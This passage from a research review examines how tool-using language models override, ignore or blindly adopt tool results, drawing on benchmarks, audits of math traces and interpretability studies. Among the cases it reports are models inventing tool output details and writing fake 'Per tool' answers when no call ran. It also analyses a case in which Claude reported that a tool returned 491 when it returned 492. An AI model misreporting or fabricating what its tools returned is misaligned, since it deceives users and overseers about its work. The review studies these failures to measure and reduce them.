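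An empty output is harder to interpret, because it could mean that a command succeeded and had nothing to print, that a search found nothing, or that something went wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, warns that an empty output looks like a failure to a model, and suggests replacing it with text such as "(completed with no output)". *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) counts results such as "Not Found" and "[]" as tool execution failures when the agent can't recover from them. But an empty list can be the right answer, for instance when a user asks for all unpaid invoices and there are none.

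A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat "nothing found" as proof that nothing exists. Jeffries's search could lead to this mistake because it had a million-character cut-off. Seven of the archive's 14 longest documents contained at least one word that appeared only after the cut-off, so a search for that word would wrongly suggest that the document didn't contain it.

Sometimes the software removes information from a tool's result before the model sees it. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, found this in their own agent, which looks for the causes of computer faults. The software cut long results at a fixed number of characters, which damaged 3,827 of 11,189 outputs. The fields always came in the same order, so the cut nearly always removed the same ones. In the shortened results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls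 and another in only 4.7%. The longest prompt used less than 6% of what the model could accept, so the software didn't need to save space.

Cuts are much rarer in some other systems. *TurnCost* (2026) found markers for cut text in 0.92% of the outputs that coding agents received, though those outputs were spread over 367 of 600 runs. Such markers at least indicate to the model that something is missing.

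The effect on answers depends on whether the model can find the information elsewhere. Sehgal and colleagues restored the faulty cut in a controlled experiment. The agent identified the right process in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it, but the cut raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. In a harder case, where the lost list held the only clear evidence, the agent succeeded in none of five runs with the cut and three of six without it. They regard the effect on accuracy as unproven, and eleven runs are too few to settle it.

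## Ignored results: planted conflicts and audits of traces

The reading tests give little evidence about overrides, because on most of their questions the model had no answer of its own to prefer over the tool's. Planted conflicts use questions the model can probably answer by itself. Audits of traces look for runs in which a working tool returned the correct result but the final answer contradicted it.

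Published rates of ignored results range from under 1% to about 50%. Much of this spread comes from the choice of denominator, which may be all tasks, only the wrong answers, or only the cases where the model and the tool disagreed.

### ToolFailBench: made-up values in five professions

Soni's ToolFailBench has 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value chosen to contradict what a model is likely to remember. For example, a stock-price tool returns $247.83 for a share whose price would be about $180 going by the training data. The other 250 tasks are controls, such as explaining a financial term, where the model has the same tools but should answer without them.

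The model decides whether to call a tool. If it does, the software adds the planted result to the conversation and blocks further calls, so the model has to write its answer from what it has. Each of the 750 tasks then gets one of four labels:

- **Tool-Skip:** no call ran. This includes refusals and calls that the model only typed into its answer as text.
- **Result-Ignore:** the call ran, but the answer doesn't reflect the result. It may give the remembered value, some other value or nothing specific.
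- **Output-Fabrication:** the call ran, but the answer adds details that the tool never returned, such as a date or a statistic.
- **Correct:** the answer uses the result and adds nothing of this kind.

A fixed set of rules and two judge models each propose a label, and the majority decides. The table shows the results for nine of the 19 models, as percentages of the 750 tasks. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the tasks in which no call ran.

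| Model | Correct | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented output | Ignored, when a call ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
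| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 38.3 |

Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the tool's result in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks and skipped the tool in 12% to 29%. The other two, both Llama-3.1 models, ignored 11% and 30% of results. They also called tools on 78% and 98% of the controls, compared with at most 1.6% for the other models. How often a model calls tools is therefore a poor guide to whether it will use the results.

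A user may not be able to tell whether a model skipped a tool or overrode its result. Soni left two small models out of the main comparison because none of their calls ran. Some of the models' answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. For one of the two models, the software that reads the calls may be partly why they didn't run.

The low override rates apply to models that were strictly instructed to use the tool's result. The system prompt for the finance tasks describes that result as "ground truth" and forbids replacing it with a remembered value, however surprising it is. Without such an instruction, models might override the tool more often.

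The planted values are also made up, so the benchmark measures whether a model follows the tool, not whether its answer is true. A model that answered $180 would fail even if $180 were the real price, and a model that accepted everything a tool returned could get a perfect score. That is a reasonable test for an application whose database is more reliable than the model's memory, but it can't show whether a model would reject a tool result when it should.

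Small differences between the models probably mean little, because the three raters had a raw agreement of only 86% on the Result-Ignore label, which is low for a failure that affects a few per cent of tasks. The median model ignored 12.2% of results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, by the fixed rules alone and without the Llama models. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and market values compete with the tool's results. But the raters agreed least about the finance tasks, so scoring may account for part of the gap.

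### MemToC: separating correct results from false ones

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) controlled whether the tool's output was correct and measured whether the model's answer was. They collected 542 factual questions with verified answers and first asked a model each one without a tool, requiring its best guess. Then they asked again, this time showing the model a correct or false tool output. They told the model to use the output "together with your judgment", so it was free to disagree.

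In one example, the model correctly answered that Harry Morgan played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. When the tool output gave McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer in the series, the model gave his name instead.

The table shows how often four models chose each source, as a percentage. The last column covers a separate test in which the tool reported that its service was unavailable.

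| Model | Followed a correct output | Kept its own correct answer against a false output | Repeated a false output when its own answer was also wrong | Declined to answer after an error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.1 | 17.1 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.8 | 6.5 | 86.0 | 80.6 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 86.3 | 9.2 | 79.4 | 99.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 86.0 | 10.9 | 78.4 | 73.9 |

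Varlamov and colleagues define the rate of following a correct output over questions that the model had answered wrongly by itself. By that definition, the models failed to follow a correct tool in 7% to 14% of cases. Overrides make up at most that share, because a model can also fail to follow the tool by declining to answer, mentioning both values or giving a third one. However, an appendix describes the rate as pooled over every question with a correct output, which would include those the model could already answer. If the appendix is right, the models may have followed the tool somewhat less often when they disagreed with it.

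The four models followed a correct tool in around 90% of cases, but when the tool's output was false, they kept their own correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. A model that copied every output would get 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and all four were fairly close to that. Two annotators read 120 responses to false outputs, and none of the responses mentioned a disagreement with the model's own knowledge.

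Some of the answers that the models abandoned were guesses they wouldn't normally have offered. In a pilot test that allowed "UNKNOWN" as a reply, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 104 of 107 questions. It's not surprising that a model drops such a guess when a tool returns a definite name.

The rates also depend on details that have nothing to do with whether the tool is right:

- Across three wordings of the same instructions, the share of correct answers that a model kept varied by 7 to 15 percentage points.
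- The prompt contained a sentence telling the model that it couldn't call the tool again. When the researchers removed it, Llama followed a correct output 9.3 points less often.
- When they presented the output as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen followed it 25 points less often if it was correct and 35 points less often if it was false.
- In an earlier version of the benchmark, replacing most of the false values with more carefully chosen ones made the models repeat them 15 to 22 points more often.

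All four models are small and date from 2024. Varlamov and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B once, in a compressed version. It followed a correct output in 96% of cases and kept its own correct answer in 21% of cases when the tool was wrong. The second figure was 84% in an earlier version of the benchmark, so the percentages depend on the set-up. In the released benchmark, though, all five models rely heavily on the tool whether or not it is right.

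### False results from code and search

Larger and newer models also accept false results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 models use code to evaluate arithmetic expressions, and altered the numbers in the output before the models saw them. The milder version multiplied or divided each number by up to two and reversed the sign of half of them. In this version, the models adopted the false result in 35.5% of runs on average. Muse Glimmer-30B did so in 4.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 nano in 60.4%. The paper's "override rate" of 33.5% is how often a false tool result displaced an answer that the model could get right without the tool, which is the opposite of an override as the term is used here. When the output was correct, six of the models gave the right answer 99.8% of the time, so they almost never overrode correct code on these problems.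 The same six adopted 40.2% of false numbers that came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when the user supplied them. In a smaller test with web search, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the plausible false results.

### Conflicts between two answers from the same model

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, studied conflicts that arose naturally rather than planting them. They asked each model questions from standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge twice, telling it to use only its memory the first time and only its tools the second. When the two answers differed, they asked the model to resolve the conflict.

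GPT-4o's two answers differed on 14.1% of questions, and the two answers from a small Llama-3 model trained for tool use differed on 83.2%. But the "tool" answer in this study is the model's own answer after using a tool, so wrong arguments or misread outputs can make it incorrect, and a difference between the two answers doesn't show which one is right.

This weaker control makes a large difference for some models. When GPT-4o's tool answer and memory answer differed, the tool answer was more often right. Only the tool answer was right on 7.2% of all questions, and only the memory answer was right on 2.7%. For QwQ, a reasoning model, the figures were 5.6% and 33.4%. QwQ would have done much better by ignoring its tool answers, as the rule from the probability section predicts when a model's calls are less reliable than its memory.

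The measure closest to an override is Cheng and colleagues' "memory bias", which is how often a model sided with its memory when only the tool's answer was right. It ranged from 16% to 51% across the seven models and was 42% for GPT-4o. Because it counts only questions on which the tool alone was right, it can't be compared directly with ToolFailBench's much lower rates. Those questions were 7.2% of the total for GPT-4o, so the model wrongly sided with its memory on 3.0% of all questions. The same calculation gives between 0.2% and 3.7% for the seven models.

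These figures are rough. Cheng and colleagues sometimes describe the bias rates as shares of all outputs, which would change their meaning. They also give an average conflict rate of 49.8%, but the seven rates in their table average 39.9%.

### An audit of 32,000 mathematics traces

The strongest evidence that models ignore correct tool results comes from mathematics. Xu and colleagues, who reported the model that answered 18 after its code returned 17, studied open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained these models by reinforcement learning to write and run Python while reasoning.

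The problem with the answer 17 takes only a few lines. A point on the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9 has a squared distance from the origin of

*x*² + (½*x*² − 9)²

Writing *u* for *x*² turns this into ¼*u*² − 8*u* + 81. The expression is smallest at *u* = 16, where it equals 64 − 128 + 81 = 17. The nearest points are therefore (4, −1) and (−4, −1).

The model could have ruled out 18 by trying *x* = 4, which gives *y* = −1 and a squared distance of 16 + 1 = 17. The squared distance is 18 at the two points where the curve crosses the *x*-axis, so the model may have assumed that these were the nearest points.

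In a second case, the problem asks how many sides a convex polygon has if all but one of its interior angles add up to 1,070°. The full sum must be a multiple of 180°, and the missing angle must be less than 180°, so the full sum is 1,080° and the polygon has eight sides. The tool returned the correct answer, and the model again gave a different one.

To find out how common such cases were, Xu and colleagues used a language model to check more than 32,000 traces. This judge received the question, the standard solution, the full response and the final answer. It labeled whether the tested model's reasoning contradicted the code's output and, if so, which one the model had followed. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained a contradiction. In more than half of those contradictions, the model followed its own reasoning.

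Xu and colleagues separately looked for wrong answers that a model gave even though its code had returned the correct result. They checked four models on four sets of problems, and these ignored results made up at least 15% of the errors in each of the 16 combinations.

The two findings are consistent because the code can also be wrong. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers contain a contradiction, and the model rejects the code's output in 60% of those, or 30% of all its errors. If the code was right in half of these cases, ignored correct results account for 15% of the errors. In the other half, the code's output was also wrong, so accepting it would not have helped.

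### How models justify dismissing a result

The prompts for some of the mathematics models may encourage them to dismiss results. The prompt for SimpleTIR, one of the models in the study, describes the code's result as only auxiliary and adds, "you can choose to believe or not believe it". The prompt for another model, DemyAgent, presents the tool as a way to calculate precisely and verify a result. A model with such instructions could reasonably treat its own derivation as the main work and the code as a second opinion. ToolFailBench's instruction to treat the tool as ground truth is nearly the opposite. However, the prompts for ToRL and VerlTool don't give the model permission to disbelieve the result, and Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the wording made a difference.

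A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to which source it will choose. Yang and colleagues examined runs in which two Qwen reasoning models gave the user a false number from code. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, respectively, and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Likewise, when a model in the mathematics traces writes that the code looks doubtful, that doubt may not be what decided its answer.

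A justification can also hide the conflict, as when GPT-4o claimed that the decimal its program returned was equal to the suggested fraction. A search for traces in which the model openly distrusts the tool would miss such cases.

### One set of runs, four rates

An audit of errors and a test with planted conflicts can give very different percentages for the same behaviour. Suppose that a model with a code interpreter attempts 1,000 problems and gets 200 wrong, and that in 30 of those 200 the code had returned the correct result. The model's own reasoning contradicted a correct result in 100 runs, which were those 30 and another 70 in which the model accepted the result.

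| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored correct results among wrong answers | 30 / 200 | 15% |
| Ignored correct results among all runs | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| Ignored correct results among runs with a correct result | 30 / 830 | 3.6% |
| Ignored correct results among disagreements with a correct result | 30 / 100 | 30% |

The third row assumes that the code also returned the correct result in all 800 runs that ended well. The audit of mathematics traces reports the same kind of rate as the first row. ToolFailBench reports a share of all its tasks, like the second row, and MemToC reports a share of disagreements, like the fourth.

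Accuracy figures from Xu and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how often real models ignore a correct result. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, their models with at least 7 billion parameters failed 15% to 18% of the time. If 15% of those errors were ignored results, the models ignored a correct result in 2% to 3% of runs. The four models of 7 billion parameters failed about half of a set of Olympiad problems and more than two thirds of a set called Minerva. At the same 15% share, they would have ignored a correct result in about 7% of runs on the Olympiad problems and 10% on Minerva. A developer therefore can't work out from the share of errors alone how often users will meet the problem.

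Most models in ToolFailBench ignored results in 0.7% to 5.5% of all runs, Cheng and colleagues' figures imply 0.2% to 3.7%, and the mathematics models ignored results in 2% to 3% on MATH-500. These shares are similar partly by coincidence, because the studies contain different numbers of conflicts. Soni built a likely conflict into every task that needed a tool, while Cheng and colleagues found that the tool alone was right in fewer than one question in ten.

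The studies still differ when only disagreements with a correct or supposedly correct tool are counted. The rate is about 1% to 7% for most models in ToolFailBench, at most 7% to 14% in MemToC on its stated definition, and 16% to 51% in Cheng and colleagues' study. It is unknown for the mathematics models, because Xu and colleagues don't report how many times a model abandoned its own wrong reasoning for a correct result. Different denominators therefore explain much of the contrast between 1% and 15%, but not all the differences between the studies.

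### How far to trust the judge models

Some of the remaining difference may come from labelling. To detect ignored results, Xu and colleagues asked the judge only whether the code's result was correct, not why the final answer was wrong. A misreading, such as GPT-5.1's truncated pH, would therefore count as an ignored result. A judge might also count a run in which one program gave the right answer but a later, faulty program caused the model to give a wrong one.

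Even a fairly accurate judge could inflate a figure of this size. Suppose 10% of a model's errors are true overrides, and the judge finds them all but also wrongly flags 5% of the other errors. The measured share would be 10% + 4.5% = 14.5%. Xu and colleagues report no human check of the labels, so their 15% could be too high, or too low if the judge missed some overrides.

The other benchmarks give more information about their labels. In ToolFailBench, the two judge models together overruled the fixed rules in 8.4% of cases, often because an answer had stated the tool's value in different words. This raised the average share of correct tool use from 71% to 75%. Varlamov and colleagues labelled answers mainly with software that matched them to the known values, and they checked its labels against human labels on 167 responses. The software identified every case in which the model had followed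 the tool, but only 71% of the cases in which the model had declined to answer.

### Task, training and long reasoning

The kind of task probably matters more than the labelling. A model can't work out today's share price, and its memory of the price is probably out of date, so deferring to the tool is sensible. Some doubt about the tool's result is sensible when a model is solving a geometry problem, because it has its own derivation and its program might have calculated the wrong thing. MemToC can't test cases like the geometry problem, because Varlamov and colleagues removed 1,343 questions whose answers required a calculation.

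Models reached 99.8% accuracy on arithmetic when given correct code, so calculation alone doesn't make them ignore their tools. In that test, the program only had to copy an expression from the question. For the curve, the model first had to turn the problem into a program, so it could doubt whether the program was right. This explanation fits all the results, but none of the studies gave the same models both kinds of task under the same instructions.

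Training also makes a clear difference. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are almost the same size, but in ToolFailBench Llama ignored more than five times as many results. The gap between the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen was about as wide. Within each family, the larger models ignored fewer results, so both training and size seem to matter. Reinforcement learning may also have affected how the mathematics models treat results. If a model often gets the right answer by trusting its own reasoning over a faulty program, this training could strengthen the same habit when the program is right. Xu and colleagues didn't compare the models before and after this training, so this is a guess.

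Long reasoning before the call could have a similar effect. By the time the code runs, the model may have written several paragraphs supporting one answer. Those paragraphs, along with the model's memory, could then outweigh a single line of output.

The evidence on whether reasoning makes models more likely to ignore tool results is mixed. In ToolFailBench, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and Grok-4.1 Fast ignored 3.1% and 1.6% of results, which are typical rates for that benchmark, but the tasks asked for values that the models could not have found by reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length adopted 19% of false code results, compared with 38% for the version that doesn't, so reasoning made that model more likely to reject false results. Whether it also leads models to reject correct results on harder problems is still unknown. Researchers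 could test this by giving a model the same correct output either before or after it has written out its own solution.

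## What happens inside the model when its answer and the tool's differ

A trace records what a model wrote, but not why it chose one value over another. Researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes as it produces each token. In one published case, researchers used those numbers to find where a model got the value it reported instead of the tool's. Other studies use them to predict whether a call is wrong before the tool runs.

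### Features, attribution graphs and probes

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list layer by layer. The two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). When a tool returns 492, attention carries that number forward to the point where the model writes its answer.

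A feature is a direction in the model's activations, or a particular pattern across those numbers, that tracks a concept. One feature might be active on text about Texas and another on numbers that end in 91. To find features, researchers train a second network to reproduce the model's activations using only a few active components at a time. They then label each component based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The labels are interpretations, so a feature labelled "deception" may respond to something broader.

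An attribution graph maps which features caused a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calculates the strength of each arrow in the graph by multiplying one feature's activity by the weight of its connection to the next. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues' graph of this ran from Dallas features through Texas features to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

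That last test is important because the graph describes a simplified substitute for the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The original method also takes the model's attention as given, so it shows what information moved from one token to another but not why.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations to predict one thing, such as whether a tool call is wrong. They need labelled examples, but they don't need to understand how the model works.

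### The tool returned 492 and Claude reported 491

In automated audits of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that when a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model would claim that the tool had returned the expected one (system card, February 2026). In one test, the researchers gave the model a mathematics problem whose answer was 491 and a tool that returned 492. The model said that the tool had returned 491.

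An initial analysis turned up features related to bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model was trying to deceive. They computed an attribution graph, which suggests the following sequence:

1. While reading the prompt, the model worked out the answer from a description of the program. An "ends in 91" feature was active there, before the model had called the tool.
2. The tool returned 492, and an "ends in 92" feature was active on that result.
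3. When the model came to report the result, attention to the tool's output made 492 more likely, and attention to the earlier computation made 491 more likely.
4. The earlier computation had the stronger influence, and the model wrote 491.

Other models have similar features for digits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers below 100 and found neurons that track the last digit of the sum and others that track the tens digit.

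A model gives every possible next token a score, and each of the two routes raises the score of its own answer. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their scores, so the relative likelihood of the two answers depends on how much each route adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier computation adds 5 to the score of 491, the tool's output adds 4 to the score of 492, and the scores are otherwise equal. Then 491 is about 2.7 times as likely as 492. If a different prompt raised the tool's contribution from 4 to 6, 492 would be about 2.7 times as likely as 491. This could explain why small changes in wording had such large effects in MemToC, though Varlamov and colleagues didn't examine activations.

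### Was the model trying to deceive?

Anthropic concluded that the model was not trying to deceive when it inserted 491. The graph gives moderate support for this conclusion. It explains the number without any aim to mislead, since the model had already computed 491 and attention brought that value forward, but graphs can miss mechanisms. The system card doesn't describe a follow-up test like the one with Texas and California, such as suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model would then report 492.

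However, features linked to deception and mistakes did become active on the tokens after the false report. The researchers checked this in two other ways. They used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, and it described the assistant as about to complete a deceptive response. They also had the model write the user's next message, and it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model recognised its report as false after making it.

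Features that became active after the model wrote 491 can't have caused it to write that number, though they suggest that it had the information it needed to correct itself. It's also unclear what these features represent. A feature for false statements might be active whenever the model reads one, regardless of who wrote it or why. The oracle is too imprecise to settle this. It described the model as giving "a subtly wrong answer", but 491 was the right answer to the problem and was wrong only as a report of the tool's output.

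### When the model's early answer is wrong

Because the tool was wrong in this case, the user received the correct answer to the problem, along with a false account of the tool's output. The case therefore shows how an override happens, but not how it can produce a wrong answer when the tool is right. It is a single analysed episode, and Anthropic doesn't say how often a model reports its earlier computation instead of the tool's output.

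The same mechanism could cause errors when the tool is right. If a model settled on $1,500 while reading the loan question, that figure could compete with the $1,576.25 in the table. Which figure the model gave would depend on how strongly it represented its wrong answer. If wrong early answers are usually represented more weakly than right ones, models will give the tool's correct answer more often than the 491 case suggests.

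In a second case in the same system card, a wrong answer overrode a correct one, though no tool was involved. While solving a geometry problem during training, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that a triangle's area was 24 cm², but kept writing 48. In its final response, it derived 24 correctly and then gave 48 as the answer. Anthropic had mistakenly rewarded the model for answering 48. In the attribution graph, the answer traced back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the question.

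This suggests that a memorised answer can override a correct result the model has just written, so it might also override a calculator's correct output. But this case is unusual because the reward was wrong. Anthropic didn't see such distressed switching between answers in ordinary pilot use, and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

Models may often form answers before they start reasoning in words. *MicroLens* (2026) tested this by prompting Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, to reason step by step. Before the model had written any reasoning, the top word decoded from its activations was the correct answer for 89–92% of questions that required a single remembered fact and 39–63% of questions that required several steps. The study counts correct early answers, so it doesn't show how often a model has already formed a wrong answer that could conflict with a tool's.

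A value can also be present in the activations without determining the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports on trials in which a model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. In one test with competing variables, a probe on the last layer identified the right value in 73.9% of these errors, compared with about 2% by chance. A model that gives the wrong number after a tool call may therefore still have the right one in its activations.

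### Memory against context

Most research on this kind of conflict uses written passages instead of tools. Researchers show a model a statement that contradicts something it learned in training and record which version it gives. Much of this work focuses on attention heads, the units within an attention layer. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced an earlier finding that strengthening or weakening certain heads changes how often a model gives the fact instead of the false statement.

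*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found something similar in models that process images. When an image conflicted with common knowledge, a small set of attention heads in the upper layers resolved the conflict. Overall, attention pushed the answer towards the image, while the MLP layers pushed it towards what the model had learned. This division only partly fits the 491 case, where attention carried forward both the tool's result and the model's own answer, and the model gave its own.

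Individual heads don't have fixed roles either. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) ranked heads by how strongly they favoured a passage into which researchers had substituted a false detail. Half of the top-ranked heads had the opposite effect when the conflicting passage was more coherent. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes from such results that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source. A developer is therefore unlikely to find one head that makes a model rely on its tools.

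The order of events may matter more. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes several situations in which a model's memory and its context compete directly, including conversations where the model commits to an answer before it sees the conflicting text. In these situations, it identifies the strength of the model's memory as the main influence on which one the model follows. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity reduced the odds of following the context by 31–40%. For a model that followed the context 90% of the time, that would mean a drop to about 85%. These results make it more plausible that reasoning at length before a tool call encourages overrides, but they don't test that idea.

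Tool outputs also reach the model as text, so they probably compete with the model's own answer for influence too, but the rates are probably different because models respond to how a prompt labels a source. In MemToC, Qwen was less likely to follow an output when it was presented as a retrieved passage. The model's own answer may also be a fresh calculation, as 491 was, and popularity can't be measured for a calculation. Cheng and colleagues studied tools directly and found fewer conflicts in models above about 70 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models have richer internal representations, but they inferred this from the models' answers and didn't examine activations.

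### Predicting wrong calls from activations

Probes could help earlier, by flagging a wrong argument before the tool runs. Yeats and colleagues tested this on the BFCL calls they had collected from open models. They left out the least accurate models and recorded the others' activations at the last token of every call, in every fifth layer. They trained a separate probe for each of these layers on 70% of the calls and tested it on the rest.

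They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong call a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For most models, AUROC was above 0.80 in most layers, and it was about 0.06 higher on average for the 70-billion-parameter models than for those with about 8 billion. Probes worked best in the middle to late layers.

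A probe with an AUROC above 0.80 can still raise many false alarms. When the researchers set the probes to catch 90% of wrong calls, those on the later layers of the largest models also flagged about 34% of right calls. For models with about 8 billion parameters, the figure was 50–60%. The best model, watt-tool-70B, got 8.8% of its calls wrong. In 1,000 of its calls, a probe with the average rates for models of that size would flag 79 of the 88 wrong calls and 310 of the 912 right ones, so about four in five flags would be false alarms.

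Yeats and colleagues don't give detection rates for individual error types, so it's unclear how well the probes catch wrong values. Such a rate would be imprecise anyway, because watt-tool-70B's test data would contain only about nine wrong values. Instead, the researchers trained probes on wrong values, missing arguments and unreadable calls and tested them on wrong types, invented names and unnecessary calls. They also did the reverse. Many models scored above 0.75 in both directions. Results were similar when wrong values were among the error types left out of training.

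The researchers take this as evidence that the probes detect a general property of incorrect calls. But the probes may simply be detecting the programming language. Java and JavaScript questions account for 48 of watt-tool-70B's 66 errors, but only 102 of its 684 correct calls. A detector that flagged only Java and JavaScript calls, and flagged all of them, would have an AUROC of about 0.79 for this model. It could also carry over from one error type to another if both were concentrated in those languages. The study doesn't report results within a single language, which would show how much the probes detect beyond the language.

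The programming language can't explain every result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made most of its errors on Python questions, and probes on it reached 0.90–0.95. But most of those errors were values of the wrong type, which a probe might recognise from how the model wrote the call. Probes reached only 0.72–0.83 on Hermes-3, which has the same base model and made far fewer type errors.

### Probes compared with repeated sampling

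*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by researchers at Amazon, shows why a probe's accuracy needs a baseline. The researchers trained probes on the last layer of three open models while the models called calculators for health, finance and similar subjects. They compared the probes with a method that has the model write the call three times and flags disagreement. The third column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the accuracy of a detector that never flags a call. All figures are percentages.

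| Model | Probe accuracy | Accuracy if every call passes | Wrong calls caught by probe | Wrong calls caught by repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86 | 76 | 53 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73 | 57 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen-7B | 74 | 83 | 62 | 45 |

For Qwen-7B, the probe was less accurate than accepting every call as correct, although it caught 62% of the wrong ones. In the other two models, repeated sampling caught more errors than the probes did and raised almost no false alarms, but it requires running the model several times. The comparison is rough because, judging by the published figures, the two methods were tested on different proportions of wrong calls from Llama. The results may also overstate how well the probes work. Healy and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data for testing, but for two models the counts in their results add up to the full 2,411 calls, which suggests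 that the results include training examples.

### Does the model "know" that its call is wrong?

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that helps separate wrong calls from right ones, but that information could be about the question's difficulty rather than an error in the call. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's program would pass its tests. A probe that picked up prompt length could therefore seem to detect the model's uncertainty about its code.

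The timing of a measurement also matters. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) studied how four small models choose among tools. A model's attention to the right tool's description predicted success with an AUROC of 0.751 while the model was writing its choice, but 0.603 just before it began. Yeats and colleagues' probes read the activations after the model had finished the call, so they don't show that the model had any sign of the error when it chose the arguments.

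*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing for knowledge. It trained one probe to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the correct answer, and treated disagreement between them as a sign of error. If the second probe is right when the model is wrong, the model may have computed the correct digit and failed to use it. But the numbers in the question were also readable in an early layer, so a flexible enough probe might have done part of the calculation itself.

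A probe may find information that the model has computed at a position where that information has no effect. *MicroLens* asked Gemma for the capital of the state or country containing a given city. Replacing the state or country in the activations at the city's name could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time, but the model didn't use that information at the position where it gave its answer.

To find out whether a model uses a sign in its activations that its call is wrong, researchers would have to change that sign and see whether the model rewrites the call. Yeats and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. Their probes could still warn of wrong calls if developers can reduce the number of false alarms.

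## Trials of remedies: prompts, confidence checks, retraining and fixed software rules

A remedy for overrides clearly helps only if the model overrides fewer correct results without accepting more false ones. When a tool works properly, false results come from wrong calls. Most experiments instead plant false outputs, which are easier to control but may give the model different clues that a result is wrong.

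Few trials measure both how models handle false tool outputs and how often they override correct ones. Many researchers set out to make models more sceptical of their tools, so they have better data on false outputs.

### Using the model's confidence in its code

The main remedy aimed at overrides comes from Xu and colleagues, who built it for the kind of mathematics models they had audited. It needs no retraining and works in three steps:

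1. Software pauses the model when it has written a program and is about to receive the output.
2. At each token of the program, the software takes the highest probability that the model gave to any token. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities.
3. If the score is at least 0.96, the software adds a sentence to the model's reasoning, in the first person, which ends "i should believe the code execution result". If the score is lower, the sentence tells the model to consider improving the code or changing its reasoning.

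For a program of *n* tokens with top probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

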